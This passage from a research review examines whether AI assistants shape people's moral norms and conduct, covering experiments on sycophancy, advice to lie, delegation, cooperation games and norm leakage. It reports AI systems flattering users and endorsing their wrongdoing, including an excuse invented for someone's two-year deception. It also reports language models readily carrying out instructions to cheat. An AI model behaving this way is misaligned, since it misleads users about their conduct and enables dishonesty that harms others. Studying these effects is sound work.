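The rates also leave out replies that took no explicit side, and the median model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests. For the forum posts, the models had to answer with just a verdict, which is not how people normally use them (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, the preprint of the same paper). The tests date from March to August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

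It is also debatable which humans to compare the models with. The forum's endorsement rate was zero only because of how the researchers chose the posts, so any other judge would look lenient by comparison. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the method in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*. In reply, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

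The effects on users don't depend on this baseline. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to a sycophantic AI that endorsed their conduct or one that disapproved of it. In Studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply from the AI. In Study 3, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with the AI for eight turns. Participants in all three studies then rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were, on 7-point scales, with the sycophantic AI.

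| Study | People | What the researchers also varied | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, imagined conflict | 804 | Warm or machine-like style | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| 2b, imagined conflict | 801 | Whether the reply supposedly came from an AI or a person | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| 3, own conflict | 800 | Nothing | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been flattered. Neither a warm style nor the belief that a person had written the reply made a detectable difference to people's judgments. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them.

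These experiments show that the side an AI takes matters, but they don't measure how much harm flattery does on its own. In Study 3, the researchers told the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from this AI making people more contrite. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that users often took "neutral" replies as approval.

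People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted the AI more. Many called it "objective" or "fair", which suggests that they did not recognise the flattery.

Warning people that an AI is sycophantic may not do much to reduce its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic AI. For some, a banner above the chat warned that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this harms relationships. The warnings lowered people's moral trust in the AI by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, respectively. Neither had a significant effect on how right people thought they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

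The title slightly overstates the evidence on this. People who saw the warnings rated themselves slightly less in the right, by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Differences that small could easily be chance, but the data don't rule out a real reduction of up to about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had decided in advance would be worth noticing. The evidence on repair is firmer, at least for the longer warning, which had practically no effect on it.

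### A verdict on one quarrel or a general norm?

Suppose the bookkeeper has corrected her wrong figure without telling the client, and asks the assistant whether that was bad of her. It replies that she was being considerate to a busy client. She might take this as a verdict that she did nothing wrong this time, or as a norm that people in her position don't need to own up to small errors. Only the norm would affect how she handles her next mistake, or how she treats a junior colleague who makes one.

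Some sycophantic replies convey a norm. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from the study in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the user's intentions and added that bins are "typically expected to be available in public parks". A user who believed this would have a false idea of what parks are expected to provide, and could apply it in any park.

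Other replies are tied to one person's motives. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship", an excuse that would be hard to apply to anyone else.

Cheng and colleagues measured only how participants judged their own cases. Participants rated whether they should apologise for what had happened, do something to make it better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. Even the last rating concerns the participant's own conduct, not what people in general owe each other.

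A longer study found little sign that people learn a general lesson from an AI's flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, often about doing something questionable, such as refusing to help someone. If the flattery had taught people that they are rarely at fault, it should have reduced their intellectual humility, meaning their willingness to accept that they might be wrong. At the end, people with the sycophantic AI were as humble as people with the neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation about a conflict with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral AI, and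 were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

The flattery did affect how people felt about others. People who used the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this to how understood people felt. Participants felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic AI as by the people in their lives, who may have seemed less understanding by comparison. This could eventually make someone less patient with friends, and praise could reinforce curt habits, but neither would mean she had learned a norm about apologising.

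People therefore seem to pick up judgments about particular cases from sycophantic assistants more than they learn norms, although intellectual humility is only a rough proxy for beliefs about apology. Three weeks is also short compared with years of being told one was right.

Researchers could test the difference by reversing the roles. After a flattering conversation about how she upset a friend, a participant would read about a similar quarrel in which she was the injured party. She should be less likely than others to expect an apology if she had learned that such behaviour doesn't call for one, but just as likely if she had only been told she was in the right.

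### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked people about norms and gave them a chance to lie for money. The 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result. A reported 1 earned £0.50 and a reported 6 earned £3, though the researchers paid only a random tenth of participants. The researchers could not check individual reports, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher average would suggest lying.

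Most participants first read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Some of the advice came from people and some from GPT-J, an early language model that the researchers had trained on human advice. The table gives the results for participants who did not know whether a person or GPT-J had written their advice.

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a 6 |
|---|---|---|
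| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| To be honest, from AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19% |
| To lie, from AI | 4.59 | 32% |
| To lie, from a person | 4.58 | 39% |

Participants lied more when advised to lie, but advice to be honest did not reduce lying. Telling participants whether a person or an AI had written the advice made no difference.

Leib and colleagues think people used the advice as a justification. Someone tempted by £3 already knows lying is wrong, so she learns nothing new from advice to be honest, and following it costs her money. Advice to lie gives her an excuse and someone to share the blame with. This may be why advice to be honest failed here, while altruistic advice worked in Landes and colleagues' experiments on the laptop dilemma, where participants gave up nothing by moving a slider towards the uncle.

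As with the laptop, the asymmetry could also come partly from how much room there was for change. Without advice, the average report was 0.48 above the honest average and 2.02 below the maximum. AI advice to lie raised it by 0.61, or 30 percent of the distance to the maximum. If honest advice had been equally effective in proportion, it would have lowered the average by 0.14. The estimated effect of AI advice to be honest was close to zero, but its margin of error included reductions of up to about 0.28. The experiment therefore can't rule out that both kinds of advice are equally persuasive relative to the room for change.

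After reporting their rolls, participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate and how common it was to report a higher number than one had rolled. Those who had read advice to lie gave average ratings of 34 for appropriate and 76 for common, compared with 26 and 67 among those who had read advice to be honest. These averages come from participants who knew whether an AI or a human had written the advice, and the gaps were similar for both. This is rare direct evidence that a machine's advice can affect people's beliefs about norms.

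There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Participants who had just lied had a motive to say that everyone does it. They also knew that the AI had learned from advice written by other people in the study, so its advice was unusually good evidence of what people think. The bookkeeper has much less reason to treat her assistant's opinion as evidence of what other bookkeepers think. The questions also came within minutes, so they can't show whether the beliefs lasted.

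In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, by Kim, Wen and colleagues, a robot's advice also failed to discourage cheating overall. The researchers gave 199 Americans a similar game in which reports of 1 to 5 earned between 10 and 90 cents and a 6 earned nothing. A robot on video told some of them that cheating is morally wrong, others that it would make them a cheater, and others that a good member of their online community wouldn't cheat at other workers' expense. A control group received no such advice. There was preliminary evidence that telling people cheating is wrong worked better than the other two messages.

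With only about 50 people in each group, Kim and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. The robot's instructions had already warned that cheating would leave less money for the next participant, so even the control group had heard a reason to be honest. But three later studies with 1,693 people also failed to find robot advice that deterred cheating. In another experiment, advice about a person's role in a community reduced cheating when a human gave it, but not when a robot did.

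Machines can also encourage good conduct. People whom a robot had freed in the grid game were more likely to free someone else, and people whose robot admitted mistakes were more likely to explain their own. In both cases, the machine's behaviour may have made good conduct easier by showing players that they could free someone or that the team would forgive a mistake. The honest advice, by contrast, only repeated a rule that people already knew and had a reason to break. If this explanation is right, an assistant would do more for the bookkeeper's candor by helping her draft the awkward email to the client than by reminding her that honesty matters.

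### Letting the machine cheat

People can also become more dishonest around machines without learning anything from them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments in which more than 8,000 people instructed a machine to do a task where cheating paid. An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that requests for cheating increased when people could get a machine to cheat without telling it to, either by giving it examples to learn from or by setting it a broad goal. This happened whether or not people had a choice about delegating, so the increase wasn't only due to would-be cheats choosing to use a machine.

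The machines in these experiments gave people moral distance, a separation between a person and a wrong done on her behalf that makes the wrong easier to live with. The pricing software did the same for the shop owner who didn't ask how it made its profits. The machines did not advise anyone to cheat or set an example for people to copy.

When people had to write instructions for a language model, they did not always ask for more cheating than they asked of human agents. But Köbis and colleagues found that the models were far more likely than humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicitly banning cheating in that task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Total dishonesty can therefore rise when people delegate to models, even if their intentions stay the same.

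The two explanations predict different behaviour once people stop delegating to a machine. Researchers could test this by having people delegate a task for several weeks and then do it themselves, with the same reward for cheating. If delegating had only given them moral distance, they should be about as honest as people who had never delegated. If they cheated more, they might have come to see cheating as normal, perhaps because a machine had so often done it for them without objecting.

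## Fairness, cooperation and manners carried over to other people

Carry-over would occur, for example, if working with an AI assistant all morning made the bookkeeper more generous, less cooperative or more curt with a junior colleague when she checked his figures that afternoon.

If a woman treats a colleague badly after working with an AI assistant, he has no way of knowing why. She might be treating him as the assistant treated her. She might be less considerate after spending hours with something whose feelings she didn't need to consider, or she might have got used to giving orders. A fairer assistant would help if she is repeating its treatment of her, but not if the problem comes simply from working with a machine.

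### Generosity after twenty minutes of games

An experiment with only human players gives an idea of how much carry-over to expect. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had 96 people in a Harvard laboratory play Prisoner's Dilemmas with a series of partners. Mutual cooperation paid each player 4 units and mutual defection paid 1. Each round had a fixed chance of being followed by another with the same partner. Some participants played under rules that rewarded cooperation, and the rest under rules that rewarded defection.

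A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains a little in that round. But if the partner then stops cooperating, the player loses 3 units in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ).

| | Rules that reward cooperation | Rules that reward defection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round (δ) | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Immediate gain from defecting | 1 | 2 |
| Expected number of later rounds | 7 | 0.14 |
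| Expected later loss | 21 | 0.43 |

Participants learned to cooperate under one set of rules and to defect under the other. They then played several one-off games with anonymous partners, including a dictator game, in which giving money away earns nothing in return. People from the cooperative games gave away 22.7 percent of their money, compared with 9.5 percent for people from the uncooperative games.

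Everyone in the room had played the same games, so the dictators might have been judging the recipients by their earlier partners. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the test online with 237 Americans, whose recipients had not played the games. The gap remained, at 27.4 percent against 16.5 percent. Expectations about the recipient are unlikely to explain this, so the rules seem to have changed how people wanted to treat a stranger.

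Participants from the cooperative games also agreed more strongly that most people can be trusted. In a second laboratory experiment, with 122 people, those who had played the cooperative games also paid more to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. The punishment result is less secure, because in a follow-up, *From good institutions to good norms*, playing under a system of central punishment made people more generous afterwards but had no significant direct effect on their later willingness to punish.

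Like the sticker game with the robots, this experiment had no neutral group, so either set of rules could have caused the gap. It also ended within an hour. Peysakhovich and Rand cite other experiments in which players who moved from cooperative rules to uncooperative ones cooperated at first but soon adapted. They argue that carry-over can matter even if it fades quickly, because people outside the laboratory live under much the same rules every day, which keeps renewing the habit. The bookkeeper's daily use of her assistant could renew a habit in the same way.

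The effect appeared mainly among people who got at least one of three trick questions wrong, which psychologists treat as a sign of relying on intuition. If that is right, carry-over comes more from habit than from considered opinion, and people who stop to think can avoid it. But only 31 participants answered all three questions correctly, so the experiment might have missed a modest effect among them.

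### What a bot does and what a bot is

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, used a similar design with a machine in the first stage. Across two studies, 4,171 Americans made 83,411 choices. They first played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner they believed was either a bot or another participant. The partner was actually always a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the participant's choice from the previous round. Participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

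Unlike most studies, this design separates the effect of thinking one's partner is a bot from the effect of what the partner did. The program behaved the same way under both labels, so comparing the labels shows the first effect, and comparing the strategies shows the second.

The table gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, and an odds ratio below 1 means people cooperated less with the new human partner. The last column converts the Study 2 figures into percentages for someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time.

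| First partner | Odds ratio, Study 1 | Odds ratio, Study 2 | Chance of cooperating (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bot", compared with "human" | 0.48 | 0.74 | 43% |
| Tit for tat, compared with random | 3.11 | 1.93 | 66% |
| Always cooperated, compared with random | 1.86 | 1.60 | 62% |

Playing with a supposed bot made people less cooperative towards the next human, whatever the bot had done. In Study 1, this may have been partly because people who had just played with a supposed bot were more likely to suspect that their new partner was one too. The researchers had also paired people from the same condition, so two participants who had both faced a defecting bot could reinforce each other's uncooperative habits. Study 2 paired people regardless of condition. The difference in suspicion disappeared, and the effect of the bot label shrank but remained.

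Harrell and Traeger think that people feel less empathy towards a bot and that some of this reduction persists. In Study 2, participants reported less empathy as soon as they learned that their partner would be a bot, before either side had made a move. Adjusting for empathy moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82. This is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to feel more or less empathy. They acknowledge that switching from a bot to a person may also simply be confusing.

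The bot's strategy also mattered, and neither study detected a difference between its influence and that of a supposed human's strategy. If the effect of a partner's strategy is independent of the effect of the partner being a bot, the two odds ratios can be multiplied. Someone who would cooperate half the time after playing with a human who chose at random would then cooperate about 59 percent of the time after ten rounds with a tit-for-tat bot (0.74 × 1.93 = 1.43, and 1.43/2.43 = 0.59). Playing fairly could therefore more than offset the effect of being a bot. After ten rounds with a tit-for-tat human, the figure would be 66 percent.

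The influence of bad behaviour lasted longer. In Study 2, people moved on to a new partner after playing with a first one. The benefit of a first partner who played tit for tat disappeared by the fifth round with the new partner, and the benefit of one who always cooperated disappeared by the third. People whose first partner always defected started out much like those whose first partner had played at random, but by the fourth round they were cooperating less, and this lasted until the end.

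It is less clear that participants learned a norm. They played the same game with both partners, so ten rounds of tit for tat may have taught them only that cooperating works well in this game, or that people who take part in such studies tend to cooperate. A dictator game with a stranger, like Peysakhovich and Rand's, would have ruled out the first explanation.

The analysis also controlled for how cooperative each participant had been with the first partner, to isolate the partner's influence. But participants' cooperation partly depended on which partner they had, so the control removes any influence the partner had by changing how participants themselves behaved. It also compares unlike people, since somebody who cooperates half the time with a partner who always defects is probably kinder than somebody who cooperates equally often with a partner who returns every favour. Both problems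 probably make the published effects too small.

Tit for tat had a larger estimated effect than unconditional cooperation in both studies, although the margins of error overlapped. Participants also exploited an always-cooperating bot more than a supposed human who did the same. An assistant that answers helpfully however users treat it resembles that bot, so if the pattern holds, it would teach people less about cooperation than one that sometimes objected to bad treatment. But the bots were silent programs with a picture of a robot, and an assistant that can talk might have quite different effects.

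### Treated unfairly by a machine

Norms depend on people being willing to object when somebody breaks them, even when they lose something by it. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a machine can weaken that willingness. In four experiments, either an AI or a human gave participants (2,425 in total) an unfair share of money or tasks. In a second game, participants could give up something of their own to punish a person who had been unfair.

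In four experiments, participants punished an unfair person less often if they had been treated unfairly by an AI rather than by a human. In the first experiment, 12 percent did so after an AI had treated them unfairly, compared with 19 percent after a human had. The other three experiments added a fair player who gained when participants punished the unfair one, which probably explains why punishment became much more common. In these experiments, 64 to 78 percent punished the unfair player after unfair treatment by an AI, and 77 to 88 percent after unfair treatment by a human. One of the three took place about a year before ChatGPT's release and another about a year after, and the gap was around 10 percentage points in both.

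Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people blaming an AI less than a human for the same unfairness, so that they feel less desire to punish injustice, even when someone else commits the next wrong. If scheduling software kept giving the bookkeeper the worst shifts, she might not object, and she might then stay silent when a manager did the same to a colleague.

The word "indifference" implies that the AI changed people, but the human may have done so instead. Someone who has just been cheated by another person is angry, and may take it out on the next cheat. In that case, the people who dealt with the AI were behaving normally. Adding a group that skipped the first game would show which explanation is right. The experiments also had no participants who dealt with a fair AI, as Harrell and Traeger point out. Since the AI and the human were equally unfair, the results show an effect of who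 was unfair, but don't show whether a fairer AI would make people more willing to defend others.

AI systems' judgments can also influence people's own judgments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people, in which those who interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. The effect was larger than when people interacted with one another. The researchers attribute this to AI systems' tendency to amplify the biases they pick up and to people perceiving AI differently from other people. Participants were often unaware of the influence.

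This is a change in judgment, not in norms, but it could affect how people treat others. A manager who picks up a system's bias about who is competent may promote the wrong people while still believing that promotions should be fair.

### Commands that always work

In the studies above, people mostly reacted to a partner. Another possibility is norm leakage, in which bad manners come from their own side of the conversation. Researchers have long observed that people bring human manners such as politeness into their dealings with computers. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose that habits can now travel the other way as well. Applied to the bookkeeper, their mechanism has five steps:

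1. She finds that a curt command gets as good an answer as a polite request, so she stops bothering with "please" and explanations.
2. The assistant stays accommodating whatever her tone. It never takes offence, so she never has to apologise, and if it flatters her it makes the style more rewarding still.
3. Because the curt style keeps working, repetition turns it into a habit.
4. Because writing to a colleague feels much the same, the habit comes to mind there too.
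5. She gives the colleague orders, judges his work more harshly, and finds it irritating when he pushes back.

The idea draws on research into other habits, such as the finding that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. Gu and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and acknowledge its gaps. Nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are in daily life. Messaging apps were already making people brisk before chatbots arrived, and some users may instead practise patience with an assistant.

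The main evidence comes from *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024). In two studies, 1,261 people spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption for a photograph with a partner. Some believed the partner was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex, but it was GPT-4 in both cases. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", which had supposedly come from another participant, Taylor.

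Participants who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor 0.24 standard deviations lower. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had worked with the "AI" would give the lower rating about 57 percent of the time. In the second study, the difference was almost as large (0.21) when participants believed that Taylor would never see the rating. The researchers also checked other explanations and found that the two groups were equally likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot, and that independent judges found the groups' captions equally funny.

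GPT-4 behaved in much the same way in both groups, apart from small changes to its instructions that made "Alex" sound human. Believing they were talking to an AI made participants more demanding, and they warmed to their partner less. They can't have copied this harshness from GPT-4, since it treated both groups alike. The result fits practised habit, but it is not evidence that people imitate assistants.

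The evidence for habit is indirect. Participants had only two and a half minutes of practice, and a frame of mind could have the same effect without any habit forming. The paper does not report whether the most demanding participants also judged most harshly, as would be expected if being demanding led to harsher judgments. Nobody wrote a caption alone, so the study can't rule out that a friendly chat with "Alex" made people more generous to Taylor than usual.

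The study also offers only limited evidence about manners. Participants were no less polite to the "AI" than to "Alex", and Tey and colleagues report how people rated Taylor's work, not how they spoke to Taylor. The most distinctive prediction of norm leakage, that people will become curt with other people, is still untested. Researchers could test it by having people write feedback to a colleague after a week of work with an assistant, and asking readers who don't know the study's purpose to score the tone.

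### Less human by comparison

A warm assistant may cause a different problem by leading people to see others as less human. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2025) found that when virtual assistants and robots display social and emotional abilities, people credit them with something like a human mind, though they still rate them as less human than a person. Because people then put machines and humans in roughly the same category, their view of real people, employees in particular, moves towards their lower view of the machine, an effect psychologists call assimilation.

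According to the paper's *Methodological Details Appendix*, people who encountered a more emotionally capable agent were more willing to support poor treatment of employees. In another study, people who encountered such an agent were more likely to choose an Amazon gift card, and the researchers' analysis linked this choice to seeing people as more like machines. Participants did not see people as more like animals, the other common form of dehumanisation, which fits the idea that the machine was the source of the effect.

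Unlike Tey and colleagues, Kim and McGill compared machines that behaved differently. Emotional skill in a machine made people less considerate of others, so they were not copying the better-behaved machine. This weakens the case that a kind assistant will make its users kinder.

It also conflicts with Harrell and Traeger's suggestion that more humanlike machines might evoke more empathy and so do less damage to cooperation. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) instead uses Kim and McGill's results to advise companies to emphasise how AI differs from people. Both could be right, because cooperating with a partner in a game is different from caring about a company's employees. An experiment that varied an assistant's warmth and measured both would show whether there is a trade-off.

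### A magic word for robots and parents

Parents have worried for years that ordering Alexa around will make their children bossy. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether children who learn a way of speaking from a machine also use it with people. They had 22 children aged 5 to 10 talk with an animated tablet character that a researcher secretly controlled. The character said it sometimes started speaking very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. Other speakers then slowed down in the same way, without mentioning the word.

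| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A parent, later at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| A researcher they had not met before | 4 of 22 (18%) |

The children clearly carried the word over to people, but they used it differently. They said it matter-of-factly to the characters, while 11 of the 13 who used it with their parents made it a game. Several parents described it as an inside joke. One girl laughed and said, "You're not a robot, mama!" before she tried the word. When the researcher slowed down, most children waited patiently for the end of the question.

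So children can learn a phrase from a machine within minutes and still recognize that a person is not a machine. It is less clear from the study whether this knowledge protects their manners, since most children used the word on their parents. They may have held back with an unfamiliar adult more out of shyness than because they thought one doesn't speak to humans that way. The parents had also been in the room while the character taught the word, so the children knew their parents would get the joke.

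"Bungo" was also a harmless novelty, and a child who enjoys it as a joke has no reason to enjoy being rude. A habit of not saying "please" would be harder for the child and for a researcher to notice than a habit of saying "bungo". GeekWire reports that Hiniker thinks voice agents might still subtly influence children's habits.

### Can people keep two sets of manners?

Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, doubt that carry-over is much of a problem among adults. Journalists and technology companies worried about insults to assistants after reports in 2017 that those with female voices responded coyly to sexual abuse. Lima and Morisseau argue that there is little evidence that people who insult an assistant go on to treat others that way. Some insults are jokes or experiments, and in one study of conversations with a chatbot, users seemed aware that their words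 were harmless. Another study found that people who abused robots were also more abusive on Twitter, but its researchers attributed this to antisocial personalities rather than practice on robots. Lima and Morisseau compare the worry to the old fear that video games make people violent, which researchers have largely revised.

People treat machines differently from humans while dealing with them. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that participants' offers in a bargaining game were about 7 percent lower when they dealt with an AI than when they dealt directly with a human. Norm leakage requires this difference, because if people were as considerate to assistants as to colleagues, they would have no bad habits to carry over. The dispute is about whether they switch back promptly and completely when a person takes the machine's place.

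People seem to keep their expectations of humans and AI separate quite well if they know which is which. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 975 people play an investment game in groups, most of which included bots running on GPT-4o. In each round, an investor chose between two candidates, and the chosen one received 30 points and decided how many to return. When the bots were unlabelled, they returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4, and investors credited the humans with some of the bots' generosity. When labels showed which candidates were bots, investors learned separately what to expect from each kind.

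A generous machine raised people's expectations of one another only when they didn't know it was a machine. This suggests that people give less weight to behaviour as evidence about humans when they know it comes from a machine. The bookkeeper knows her assistant isn't a colleague, so its fairness should do little to change what she expects of the people in her office.

The human candidates did not copy the bots either. They saw the bots' messages and decisions and competed with them for investment, but in groups with unlabelled bots they returned about as much as candidates in groups without bots (11.4 points against 12.3). However, they would have lost points by copying the bots, and no individual could have gained a good reputation by doing so because everyone was anonymous. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested whether an example could overcome a fairly strong incentive to ignore it.

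The separation between bots and people is not complete. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human-bot and human-human networks*, found that people were less likely to help someone who had helped a bot than someone who had helped a person. Participants thought bots were less deserving, so they gave less credit to people who helped them. The boundary is also becoming harder to see at work, where, as Lima and Morisseau note, people now often talk to each other through interfaces that look much like the ones they use for assistants.

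The two sides may be describing different stretches of time. Tey and colleagues measured ratings right after the chat, and suggest that a "cool down" period might prevent the harshness. Lima and Morisseau are concerned with behavior in the rest of people's lives. Both positions could hold if people take a few minutes to switch manners.

How much such a lag matters depends on how often people switch between the assistant and other people. Suppose it affects the first four messages the bookkeeper sends a person after using the assistant. One-fifth of her messages to her colleague are affected if she sends them twenty at a time, and all of them are if she goes back to the assistant after every third message. The same small effect could therefore be trivial for an occasional user and constant for someone who works with an assistant open beside the office chat, even if it never becomes a lasting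 habit.

None of these experiments meets every requirement for showing that people took up a norm. Harrell and Traeger's finding about strategies in a cooperation game comes closest. To complete the test, the researchers could invite participants back a week later to divide money with a stranger, a task where what they had learned about winning the original game wouldn't help them.

| Study | Change in norm beliefs | Change in conduct towards others | Evidence that it lasted for days | Dependence on what the machine did |
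|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell and Traeger, bot's strategy | Not shown | Yes, in cooperation | None | Yes |
| Harrell and Traeger, bot label | Not shown | Yes, in cooperation | None | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not shown | Yes, in punishing unfairness | None | No |
| Glickman and Sharot | No, in other judgments | Not shown | None | Partly |
| Tey and colleagues | Not shown | Yes, in rating a stranger's work | None | No |
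| Kim and McGill | No, in how human people seem | Partly, in support for poor treatment | None | Yes, on its emotional abilities |
| Hiniker and colleagues | Not shown | Yes, in a word used with parents | About a day | Unclear, with no comparison group |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, about other players, if bots were unlabelled | Very little | None | Probably |

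## Whether an assistant can be a moral exemplar

People who cooperated more after ten rounds with a tit-for-tat bot need not have admired the bot, since people often copy whatever works. A bookkeeper could borrow an assistant's wording for an awkward email as she might from a template. The assistant becomes a moral exemplar for her only if she admires how it handles mistakes and starts to measure herself against it.

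A copied phrase is useful only where it fits, whereas someone who has adopted a standard can apply it to situations the demonstrator never faced and has a reason to keep to it afterwards. Admiration might therefore produce the lasting change that studies of copying and carry-over have not shown.

### Finding good people by admiring them

In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, the philosopher Zagzebski (2013) defines basic moral terms by pointing to exemplars, people we still admire after reflection. A good person is, roughly, a person like *that*. Many other moral theories start with a definition of goodness and use it to identify good people. On Zagzebski's view, people can recognise good people before they can say what makes them good, just as they could recognise water long before they knew its chemical composition. They can then study those good people to find out what makes them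 good.

Reflection is supposed to catch mistakes in whom we admire. A teenager may admire a con man's nerve until she thinks about his victims. If she still admires someone after learning more about them, she has a reason to trust her admiration.

Admiration also motivates people. The Gifford Archives quote Zagzebski as saying that it leads to "an imaginative ideal of oneself", which in turn makes people emulate the exemplar's motives as well as the exemplar's acts. Her exemplars are saints, heroes and sages, as Grigoletto (2018) summarises them, but her theory suggests an argument that assistants could qualify:

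1. People judge that assistants behave well morally.
2. This judgment leads people to admire assistants, and the admiration survives reflection.
3. People who admire assistants try to be like them.

### High marks for moral answers

Some good evidence supports a version of the first premise. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers used GPT-4's first answers but picked the best of 68 students' answers.

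Participants compared the passages in each pair on ten qualities and could say they had no preference. Nobody had told them that a computer wrote half the passages, and only seven people guessed. The table shows the average number of pairs, out of ten, in which participants preferred GPT-4's passage, minus the average number in which they preferred the student's.

| Quality | GPT-4's lead, out of 10 pairs |
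|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| A better person | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.0 |

A lead of 1.2 is equivalent to GPT-4 winning 5.6 pairs and losing 4.4. So participants thought GPT-4 was clearly cleverer than the students, slightly more virtuous and no more compassionate. Its passages were also about a quarter longer than theirs. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the ratings to writing style.

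Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared an AI's moral advice with an expert's, a harder test than a comparison with undergraduates. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 Americans first rated moral explanations from GPT-3.5 and from other participants, and rated GPT-3.5's slightly higher. Then 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may partly explain its higher ratings.

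The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that people reading quickly online may miss the reasons for an answer Appiah reached after long thought. Meincke and colleagues caution that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

Their own pilot study partly answers both objections. It used columns published after GPT-4's release, gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that the styles would match, and included 17 pastors, academics and other experts in ethics among its 187 participants. Participants did not know who had written what, and they preferred GPT-4's advice in 57 percent of direct comparisons. The experts preferred it in 55.5 percent, but only 11 of them made such comparisons, so experts in general could easily prefer Appiah's. GPT-4 probably gives moral advice that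 most readers find about as good as a professional's.

However, these studies rated moral *answers*, and the premise is about moral conduct. Many armed robbers could explain why armed robbery is wrong. The bookkeeper has more relevant evidence, because she sees whether the assistant admits its own errors and whether it takes her side when she is wrong. But she might misjudge that evidence. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the sycophantic AI and often called it fair. If users admire an assistant because it flatters them, their admiration fails Zagzebski's test, since it should fade once they realise they were being flattered.

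### Who gets the credit?

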